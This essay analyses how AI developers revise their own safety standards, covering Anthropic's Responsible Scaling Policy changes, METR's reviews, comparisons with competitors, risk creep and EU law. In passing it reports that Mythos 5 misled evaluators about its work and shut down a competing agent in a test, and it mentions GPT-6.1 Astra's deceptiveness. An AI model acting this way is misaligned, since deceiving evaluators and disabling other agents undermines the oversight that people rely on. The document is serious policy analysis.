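A company with provisional approval must still give its regulator the missing evidence, but a developer that writes its own safety policy can change that policy to let itself go ahead without such evidence. Four changes allow this, and outsiders will notice some of them much more easily than others.

### Four changes that let the same model through

Strictly, lowering the standard of proof means accepting less confidence that a model's risk is below the threshold. A developer can also require the same confidence but raise the risk threshold, shift the burden of proof onto people who think the model is dangerous, or stop assessing a particular risk.

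Suppose experts estimate the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. Their median estimate is 0.1%, so they think the true figure is equally likely to be above or below it. Their 95th percentile is 2%, so they are 95% sure the true figure is no higher than 2%.

Estimates like this are lopsided, since a risk can be 20 times the median but cannot be less than zero. Analysts often describe them with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve. On a bell curve, the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median. Here the 95th percentile of the risk is 20 times the median, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(20) / 1.645, or about 1.82. The mean is the median multiplied by *e* to the power of half the square of that standard deviation, which comes to 0.1% × 5.2, or about 0.5%.

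If the developer's risk threshold is 1%, the model passes on the median and the mean but fails on the 95th percentile. The evidence is the same in all three cases, so the choice of statistic decides whether the model goes ahead. A policy that requires risk "below 1%" without naming a statistic allows that choice to be made after the result is known.

The mean is the best single estimate of a catastrophe's probability, because it averages over everything the experts think possible. The 95th percentile gives more protection if the experts are unsure. The median is the hardest to defend for catastrophes, because it ignores how high the probability might be in the worse half of the possibilities. If the experts' 95th percentile rose from 2% to 5%, the median would still be 0.1%, but the mean would rise above 1%.

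Now suppose the developer's rule names the 95th percentile, so the model fails. Any of the four changes would let it through.

| Change | New rule | Why the model now passes |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 95% confidence that risk is below 2.5% | The 95th percentile is 2% |
| Lower confidence | 85% confidence that risk is below 1% | The 85th percentile is about 0.7% |
| Shifted burden | Release unless critics are 95% confident that risk is above 1% | The chance that it is above 1% is only about 10% |
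| Narrower list | 95% confidence that the remaining risks are below 1% | Dropping a risk that makes up 60% of the total cuts the 95th percentile to 0.8% |

A higher threshold is easy to spot if the policy gives a number, but a lower level of confidence is very hard to spot if the policy never stated one. Changing one verb may be enough to shift the burden of proof, and the narrower list can look like routine editing.

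### What Anthropic pledged before 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is the best-documented case of a developer changing its own standard. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would stop if the safeguards were not ready.

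The policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that Anthropic would need once a model reached certain capabilities. ASL-3 mainly addressed chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic defined it in detail and activated it in May 2025. It left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to specify them later.

The pledge had an exception, which *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces to a footnote. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was passing one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection, in which case Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation. Every commitment was therefore conditional in principle, though many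 readers did not take it that way.

### What version 3 removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The ASL-3 protections remain in the first group. The policy drops the language about not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards, as well as the series of future ASLs.

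Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now treats security strong enough to resist theft by hostile states as a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic's lower threshold for automated AI research had been a model able to do the job of an entry-level researcher. The company had promised that, at this threshold, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risk to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 drops both the threshold and the promise. The only remaining threshold for automated AI research is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

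The burden of proof also moved. Since October 2024, Anthropic had required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a capability threshold, so doubt was a reason for caution. Under version 3.0, the research threshold applies once Anthropic has determined that a model could achieve the compression, which, read literally, allows Anthropic to carry on while it is in doubt.

Anthropic added "high-stakes sabotage" to its list of risks, meaning that a model with wide access inside a company tampers with its successors or with the evidence about their safety. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons, along with references to cyber operations, which the old policy had kept under assessment without making them a formal category. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the policy for these removals. Six weeks later Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because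 of its cyber abilities, so in practice the company still acted on a risk that was not on the list.

### When Anthropic would still delay

Version 3.0 still includes a promise to stop, but a narrower one. It applies if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

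This condition will rarely hold for long, since the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart. The promise also applies only when there is clear evidence about rivals' best models, which is hard to get because rivals keep those models private.

Anthropic's second promise is that if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can. The promise does not apply if even one of those competitors lacks such an argument. If one rival adopts a better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could bear, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay. OpenAI's framework also has a clause about competitors.

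### Risk reports and roadmaps

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish more. Every three to six months it issues a Risk Report covering its public models and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. The report has to describe the threats, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic also promises to say when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models pose just as much risk.

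Anthropic's chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report. If a comparison with competitors is a major factor in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too. An outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

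Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, such as finding more jailbreaks internally than all outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic grades its own progress and calls the goals "not hard commitments". It says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it is about to miss them.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' replies

Anthropic's main argument is that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic would also lose its ability to do safety research on leading models.

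Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons from experience when it announced the change. It had expected capability thresholds to be clear moments at which it could rally governments and rivals. Instead, its models entered a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, they passed most quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. The US government had also turned towards competitiveness, and RAND, a research institute, had described the highest level on its security scale as "currently not possible".

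Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the undefined levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would have betrayed the policy's purpose. Williams and Freund consider that a fair point. They see three options for Anthropic: to pause and fall behind, to use the exception and argue that its extra risk was small, or to drop the pledge openly. They prefer the last. They also think the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

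They still list serious drawbacks. A pause would have been a credible alarm, and a report that concludes the risk is too high but defends the release will not have the same effect. Companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may weaken theirs without adding any transparency. If the problem is collective action, Anthropic should also campaign harder for regulation than it had. It could also have made more commitments that would burden it little, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

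Other critics think Anthropic broke a promise. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay defending the change, recalled Anthropic employees calling the policy an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Because Anthropic can change the document at any time, he thinks everything depends on trust.

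Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people should judge a change on its merits, without presuming that change is bad. He argues that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but not hard to change any policy for any reason. That rule is sound for a plan but fits a promise less well, because other people act on promises. Someone who joined Anthropic or argued against regulation because of the pledge cannot undo that choice.

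Amodei returned to the subject in the autumn, when Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the new policy in a list of Anthropic's failings. According to thezvi, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed sacrifices the company had made. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, which he thought had probably used up much of a lead of several months. He also said that its biological safeguards block so much legitimate work that competitors advertise their looser ones. These sacrifices show that a company can hold to a standard it has not promised to keep, but not what it would do if the sacrifice were larger.

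### METR's reviews of the risk reports

The new policy relies on reports, so it matters whether outsiders can find fault with them. METR has reviewed several since March 2026. In May it examined the part of Anthropic's February report about automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised the use of survey evidence, because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR published one review of the report as it stood and another that took into account changes it expected Anthropic to make, which suggests that the criticism had some effect.

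Anthropic's next report, in August, covered Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Mythos 5 had misled evaluators about the quality of its work and, in a controlled experiment with several agents, had shut down a competing agent.

After seeing a private version of the August report and other internal data, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought the public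 report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

These findings are compatible, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. But a developer might treat low risk as a reason not to determine whether the warning threshold has been crossed, in which case the threshold no longer provides a warning.

In a companion study, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as reported by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The threshold in version 3.0 is also a doubling of pace, so Anthropic is at about the threshold on the central estimate and well short of it at the bottom of the range. The outcome therefore depends on the burden of proof. A company with these results would fail if it had to show that it was below the threshold,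 but could continue if it had to act only when sure it was above. The comparison is rough, since the policy uses an earlier baseline, the threshold depends on what AI itself contributes, and Anthropic revised it before the August report. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Outsiders cannot check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details would show competitors how to go faster, and promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its own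 policy. His worry is reasonable, but it applies most strongly to the most important evidence.

When a company can veto or redact a review, readers of the published version cannot know whether a harsher one would have appeared. Anthropic had both powers over METR's October review of the misalignment section in its August report, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR expected different terms in future. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR's access still depends on company policy, which leaves it far less independent than a bank examiner.

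### The case for a lower standard

Suppose a developer privately believes that its next model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, but its policy requires a convincing case that the chance is below 0.25%, the target in Greenblatt's calculation. If nobody knows how to make that case, the developer can stop, or it can write a document arguing that the chance is below 0.25% anyway. Under heavy commercial pressure, it is more likely to write the document. Legislators and the public would then read that the risk is negligible, when the developer believes it is 5%. They would learn far more if the developer published its real estimate.

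This is a good argument for publishing the estimate but a much weaker one for proceeding, since a developer could announce a 5% risk of catastrophe and then stop. If the risks are independent, accepting 5% for each of five successive models means accepting about a 23% chance of at least one catastrophe.

Developers also have more reason to understate risk when their estimates have consequences. Once an estimate of 5% means a halt and 2% does not, a developer is again under pressure to write 2%. A company that estimates its own risk therefore has to choose between a candid estimate and a binding one. Having someone else make the estimate eases that choice, so reviewers' independence matters more under a lower standard than under a high one.

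The other argument for lowering the standard, which does not depend on anyone's honesty, is that waiting for better evidence has drawbacks. Anthropic's laboratory trials ended after stronger models had replaced the ones being studied, so a developer that insists on finished studies may get excellent evidence about a model nobody uses any more. Waiting also keeps a useful model from people who would benefit, such as security teams with flaws to fix. These drawbacks justify accepting weaker evidence for a use with large benefits and limited, reversible harms, but they justify much less when the potential harm is an irreversible catastrophe.

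### The case against

Critics suspect that developers relax a standard only when it starts to burden them, and Anthropic's record gives them some support. In May 2025, the month it put ASL-3 into force, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that the company no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Its stated reason was that the weapons threat at that level came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, which a few disloyal employees would hardly affect. That may well be right, but Anthropic could have given the same reason a year earlier, when the standard did not yet burden it.

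Some of this timing is innocent, because the faults in an untested rule appear when developers first have to apply it. But if developers revise honestly, some of the revisions should make the rules stricter.

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full assessments after six months of improvements instead of three; fixed testing rules became general ones; ability to replicate independently no longer triggered ASL-3 | New threshold for AI research; duty to show that models are far enough from thresholds; internal critique and outside advice |
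| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | No protection required against sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Pledge to stop, state-level security and some risks removed | Risk Reports, roadmap, sabotage threshold, outside review in some cases |

The record is mixed, and many of the changes that loosened requirements have sensible explanations. But the additions in the last row mostly require Anthropic to describe its risks, while the removals affect what it must do about them.

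Small steps also accumulate. If a developer raises its risk threshold by half at each of five revisions, the final threshold is 7.6 times the first, though no single step looks drastic. Because each revision starts from the previous version, readers tend to compare those two and lose sight of the original. Anthropic published versions 3.1 to 3.4 of its policy within five months of version 3.0. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists thresholds for automated research and novel weapons as updated since the previous report.

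The last objection is about who decides. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. All of these people may be conscientious, but they work for or oversee a company that loses revenue and falls behind rivals whenever it waits, and the people who would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe have no vote. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report and had not used it.

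### Telling an open revision from quiet erosion

Policies have to change as models do, so the useful test is whether outsiders can see that a standard is being lowered and object in time to make a difference. If the developer publishes its reasons, critics can challenge them. If it dates the change, they can compare it with what the developer was about to release. An outside reviewer can say whether the reasons match the evidence, including evidence the public cannot see. A limit fixed in advance prevents a series of reasonable changes from lowering the standard further than anyone would have agreed to at the start.

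Version 3.0 does well on the first two. Anthropic explained the change at length, recorded it in a log that goes back to 2023, and keeps old versions online. Version 3.0 is weaker on outside review. It provides for reviewers of Risk Reports and a roughly annual check that Anthropic has followed its own procedures, but nobody outside the company has to approve a change to the standard.

Version 3.0 sets no level of risk at which Anthropic would stop regardless of what its competitors did. Williams and Freund think it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its unconditional commitments. Anthropic's decision in November to delay pretraining shows that it will sometimes stop voluntarily, but outsiders cannot rely on a decision that the company is free to reverse.

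A workable limit would have to specify the risks it covers, the threshold, the statistic and who makes the estimate, because a developer can lower the standard by changing any that are left unspecified. For example, a company might commit not to deploy a model if an independent panel's 95th percentile estimate of catastrophic risk exceeds 2%. The threshold would be crude, and the first panel's estimates would be little better than informed guesses. But if the company later wanted to raise the threshold to 4% or use the median instead, it would have to say so.

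## Justifying a release by comparison with competitors

A developer that cannot show that its model's risk is below a fixed limit can instead compare the model with what competitors offer. This relative-risk argument has four steps:

1. Competitors offer systems that are as dangerous or worse, or soon will.
2. Releasing this model would therefore add little to the total risk.
3. Withholding it would hand customers and influence to less careful developers.
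4. Releasing it is therefore acceptable.

In the weak form of the argument, the developer leaves out step 3 and claims only that the release adds little risk. In the strong form, the developer claims that the release makes the world safer by drawing people away from something worse.

Comparison has an advantage when no convincing safety argument exists. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that relative risk is generally easier to measure than total risk. Evaluators can run the same test on two models, but catastrophes are so rare that nobody has the data to calculate their probability.

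### The evidence each step needs

| Step | Evidence | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar systems are available | The same demanding tests on both models, and a check of the rival's safeguards | A tester with access to both, such as AISI |
| The release adds little risk | Where attackers and other users would otherwise go, and whether two models together do more harm than one | Several developers, by pooling their records of misuse |
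| Withholding it helps less careful developers | Data on which customers switch, and a comparison of the companies' safeguards | Customers and outside assessors |
| Releasing it is acceptable | An estimate of total risk, and a threshold to judge it by | A regulator or government |

A developer can gather little of the evidence for such a comparison alone. Even its own model may be hard to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it used its ASL-3 protections without having established that the model needed them. A rival's model is harder to judge, because companies test in different ways, choose which results to publish, and have some safeguards that outsiders can't see. A developer that overestimates a rival model's capabilities or underestimates the rival's safeguards will think it can safely take fewer precautions itself. Companies can reduce these errors by testing each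 other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

A forecast that rivals will catch up is a much weaker justification for a release than proof that they already have. If releasing a model carries a 1% chance of catastrophe per year and a rival will release an equivalent model in six months, waiting until then avoids about half a percentage point of risk.

When a competitor's model is already easier to misuse, the risk a release adds depends on what attackers know. Suppose 100 people want to misuse an AI model. Developer A's safeguards stop 90% of attempts, and developer B's stop 20%. If all 100 people know that B's model is easier to misuse and can switch to it, 80 succeed however strong A's safeguards are. If only half of them know, 50 use B's model and 40 of those succeed, while the other 50 use A's model and five succeed. If A then weakens its safeguards almost to B's level, about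 40 of its 50 succeed, and the total rises from 45 to about 80.

Williams and colleagues doubt that attackers always know which model is riskiest, and note that switching models may be difficult, especially to an open model that attackers have to run themselves. Attackers can also combine models, for instance using a capable one for the parts of a plan that look harmless and one without safeguards for the rest.

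The weak form of the argument is even less convincing for unintended harm. Bad medical advice does more damage as more people receive it. One company's model doesn't make another's safer, so if each has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%.

The strong form of this argument, that a release reduces total harm, requires the developer to know how many of its users would otherwise have used something worse. Suppose harm is proportional to use, and a new model does 40% as much harm per user as its rival. If each user of the rival accounts for one unit of harm, 20 people switching to the new model reduces the total by 12 units. But if the new model also attracts 50 people who would have used neither, they add 20 units, and total harm rises by eight.

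A release lowers total harm only if the share of its users who come from the rival exceeds the new model's harm per user divided by the rival's. Here that ratio is 40%, but only 29% of users switched from the rival, so the release raises total harm. Developers build better models partly to attract new customers and new uses, so they cannot assume that most users come from a more dangerous rival.

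### OpenAI's competitor clause

The 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* has a section headed "Marginal risk". If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" what has happened, and then:

- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
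- acknowledge the change publicly
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI's announcement of the framework mentioned only a rival's release, but the clause also applies when a rival has developed a system without releasing it. The clause drew criticism from the start, as Fortune (2025) reported that April.

The requirement to remain more protective than the rival is a useful limit. If every developer adopted it, two companies could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because the one with the weaker safeguards could not use the other to justify weakening its own further. But the least careful company would still set the minimum. If its safeguards stopped 20% of attacks, the others could weaken theirs until they stopped only 21%, unless they judged that this would raise the overall risk.

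Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, reviews whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk from other companies' models and any public evidence about their safeguards. OpenAI does not apply the conditions of the competitor clause to this step, so a release could rest partly on a comparison with rivals without any formal adjustment. OpenAI does, however, promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

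OpenAI was still applying the 2025 framework when it declared GPT-6 Astra a Critical model on 1 September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported two weeks earlier that a rewrite was under way, so the clause may change. OpenAI justified Astra's release by the strength of its own safeguards, not by comparison with a rival.

OpenAI would have struggled to use the clause anyway. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman's proposal for shared standards from around the start of December, the company conceded that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Without that knowledge, it cannot rigorously confirm that a rival's safeguards are weaker.

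### Other companies' rules

By October 2025, Williams and colleagues had found comparisons with competitors' models in at least six of 13 published safety frameworks. The wording varied. Google DeepMind's framework allowed weaker security for a model if public models with weaker security had similar capabilities. Microsoft counted openly downloadable models among the tools that attackers already had. Until 2026, its framework allowed an exception when Anthropic faced less careful rivals, even if a rival was only on track to pass a capability threshold.

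Meta's framework treated a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". This definition has a serious gap because it excludes dangers that more than one model poses. If two companies each had a model that could help a terrorist build the same weapon, neither model would count as critical, because the terrorist could use the other.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU's code

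The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

A company has fewer duties under the code if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model. *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that such a company need not publish summaries of its safety framework and model report. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it may also skip independent external evaluation if the reference model complies with the code. Whether a model counts as similarly safe depends partly on benchmark results.

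OpenAI's clause gives a developer a reason to do less when a rival is careless. A careless rival doesn't help a developer get the EU code's exemption from outside evaluation, because the rival's model would not qualify as a reference. Developers will also usually know enough to make that comparison only with their own earlier models.

Benchmark results are still weak evidence of similar safety, because a test of ability can miss differences in behaviour such as GPT-6.1 Astra's deceptiveness.

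The code's security rules are closer to OpenAI's clause. Williams and colleagues read them as allowing companies to compare their models with open models, whose weights anyone can download, but find it unclear whether companies may compare safety risks with competitors' in the same way. Treating security differently is sensible, since a thief gains little from stealing a model that is weaker than a free one.

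### Trains, cars and medical devices

Regulators in other fields have long judged safety by comparison. French rules for railways and similar transport require a new system to be *globalement au moins aussi bon* (at least as good overall) as an equivalent existing one. Engineers may therefore accept slightly more risk of one kind of accident in return for less of another. Williams and colleagues cite a definition under which a new system must be no more dangerous than "the existing state of the art". With such a rule, an operator could not justify poor signalling by pointing to a worse railway, and each improvement tends to raise the standard for the next system.

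In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry concluded that the authorities should license automated driving systems only if they were expected to cause less harm than human drivers, a standard it called a positive balance of risks. This is the strong form of the relative-risk argument, and it is easier to support for cars than for AI models because an automated car mostly replaces a human driver on the same journey, and ordinary crashes are common enough to compare.

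The American system for regulating medical devices shows how comparison can go wrong. Under the 510(k) route, which dates from 1976, the maker of a moderate-risk device shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. That earlier device may have reached the market the same way, and the chain can go back to devices sold before 1976, which the FDA had never assessed for safety and effectiveness.

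In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded that the FDA's route for clearing medical devices as equivalent to older ones was not a reliable check on safety and effectiveness and could not become one. If the older device was never assessed, equivalence shows only that the new device is no worse, and the older one may have been unsafe or ineffective. The institute recommended replacing the route, but the FDA kept it.

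DePuy's ASR XL, an all-metal artificial hip, reached the market through 510(k). DePuy recalled it in 2010 after data showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years. In 2013, an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* traced its ancestry through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades.

The EU's code can avoid this problem if every reference model has had its own full assessment. If a model that qualified by comparison could serve as the reference for the next one, the code would allow the same kind of chain.

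None of these precedents lets a company weaken its protections because a competitor has weaker ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

### How small increases add up

Suppose a regulator or developer accepts any model that is at most 10% riskier than the last one. After ten rounds, the risk could be about 2.6 times the original (1.1¹⁰). If the first model had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the model after ten rounds could have a 0.26% chance. A developer with a risk threshold of 0.2% could cross it in the eighth round without approving a large increase in any single round.

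| Increase allowed per round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 6.7 times |
| 30% | 3.7 times | 13.8 times | 190 times |

The bottom row matters because nobody can measure a model's risk to within 10%. If testers cannot distinguish a model from one that is 30% riskier, a rule that permits 10% more risk may in practice permit 30% more.

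Competition makes the rounds more frequent. Suppose four developers each release a model every three months and compare it with the riskiest model on the market. There are then 16 rounds a year, and if each round raises the risk by 10%, it could reach 4.6 times its starting level within the year. If each developer compared its new model only with its own previous one, it would go through four rounds a year, and the risk of its models could reach about 1.5 times its starting level.

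These figures are the maximum the rule allows, and some new models will be safer than their predecessors. The danger is that nobody will notice when a new model is less safe. A similar problem in medicine, which statisticians call biocreep, can arise when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in 2025 that comparison could cause "risk creep" in AI.

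A fixed baseline prevents this accumulation because it does not move when a competitor releases a model. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. METR's comparison of company policies shows that Google DeepMind similarly measured the extra harm from weapons against a world without generative AI. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, but its competitor clause allows the level of protection to depend on what competitors have released.

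Fixed baselines, however, can become outdated. By 2030, a model might add nothing to what anyone can download for free and still count as dangerous by 2021 standards. Someone would then have to update the baseline, ideally in a separate, public decision rather than as a side effect of the latest release.

### When every developer makes the same argument

Suppose three companies are each holding back a model because they cannot show that it is safe. Each expects one of the others to release soon, so it releases its own. The forecasts come true, but only because the companies acted on them, and afterwards nobody can tell whether the others would have waited if one company had held back.

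A developer's forecast that its rivals will release a comparable model is not always self-fulfilling. A rival may have announced a release date, or have a record of ignoring safety concerns, and one company's restraint may have no effect on it. But a developer that wants to release has an incentive to believe that others will. A stricter rule would allow comparison only with models that rivals have already released, so the first company to release could not use this excuse.

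A release that adds little risk may still be unjustified, because the risk developers already create may be unacceptable. The example safety case in Buhl and colleagues sets a risk limit of one in ten million a year, and a developer could not meet that limit by showing that its model was no worse than a rival's. A developer that argues its model adds little risk also needs to give a reason to tolerate the total.

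Williams and colleagues compare this justification to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five companies' mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can truthfully claim that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at its mine. If this excused one company, it would excuse all five, and nobody would be responsible for the death. Some courts reject the excuse for this reason.

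Defenders can reply that a company controls only its own model, and that if its restraint would achieve nothing, it would be giving up revenue and perhaps safety research for no benefit. This is a fair reply if the company's evidence shows that restraint would achieve nothing. It doesn't work for a regulator with authority over all the companies, because the regulator can reduce the total risk instead of taking it as given. A company that makes the argument sincerely should therefore want rules that bind its competitors too. OpenAI's proposal for shared standards is at least consistent with that.

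### When the comparison is sound

The strong form of this argument works best when a company replaces its own model. If the new version is harder to misuse and no more dangerous in other ways, and the company switches off the old one, nearly all its users move to a safer model. The company can also test both models thoroughly. It still has to check that the new version does not attract many new users or risky new uses.

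The weak form works best for misuse when an equally capable model is free to download. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, so the baseline risk will not fall if the developer waits. The argument also requires that attackers know about the open model and can run it, and that the new model gives them nothing useful when combined with it. A small model that is weaker than popular open ones could easily meet these conditions.

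A company at the frontier usually cannot justify a release by comparing its model with those of competitors. If its model can do something dangerous that no available model can, there is nothing to compare it with. If a rival offers a similar model with strong safeguards, attackers still cannot freely use that capability, so releasing an unprotected equivalent would add a great deal of risk. GPT-6 Astra was in roughly this position in September 2026. Anthropic had a Mythos-class model on general sale, but its safeguards blocked much cyber work, so its availability would not have justified releasing Astra without safeguards.

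Even a sound comparison with competitors can justify only a model's release. The developer can argue that customers would get the capability elsewhere, but still needs a control or trustworthiness argument for training, testing and internal deployment.

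## Legal consequences when acceptable risk cannot be shown

A developer that cannot show that its model is acceptably safe usually breaks no law by going ahead. Most laws that apply to frontier AI punish other things, such as false statements, missing documents or harm that has already happened. EU law comes closest to making it unlawful to lack a safety argument, and plaintiffs in several lawsuits filed in 2026 are asking American courts to go further.

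| Law | What breaks it | Is it enough that the developer cannot show acceptable risk? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Failing to assess and reduce large-scale risks; withholding information | Possibly, because the developer has a duty to reduce the risk |
| California's SB 53 | Failing to publish or follow a safety framework; misleading statements; unreported incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | No |
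| Negligence | Carelessness that causes harm | No, but it can be evidence |
| EU product liability, from December 2026 | A defective product that injures someone or damages property | No, but a court may presume a defect if the company withholds evidence |
| US securities law | Misleading investors | No, if the company tells investors |
| California's unfair competition and nuisance laws | Unlawful or unfair business practices; endangering the public | Courts have yet to decide |

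### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

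No official has to approve a model before release. A developer that does nothing about a known systemic risk breaks the Act, but the Act does not define an acceptable level of risk. A developer with inconclusive evidence therefore cannot tell from the Act alone whether it may proceed.

The EU's voluntary code of practice is more specific. A company that signs it has to define tiers of risk in advance, and may develop, release or use its model only if it judges the risks acceptable. That judgment has to include a safety margin in case the company's tests missed an ability or its safeguards work less well than it thinks. If the risks are not acceptable, the company has to add safeguards, withdraw the model or take other action, and then assess the risks again.

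Under this rule, doubt counts against the developer, so a signatory to the code without a convincing safety argument should stop. But the company chooses the tiers and the margin and makes the judgment itself. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), while Meta refused to sign in 2025. The code is not law, so if a signatory went ahead anyway, the European Commission would have to show that the company had broken a duty in the Act.

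### What the Commission can do and has done

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and, if the answers are inadequate, evaluate the model itself. It can then require the developer to comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so the burden of proof at that stage is largely on the regulator.

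Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing a request for information or answering it misleadingly, so a developer that responds to doubts about its model by withholding requested information also risks a fine.

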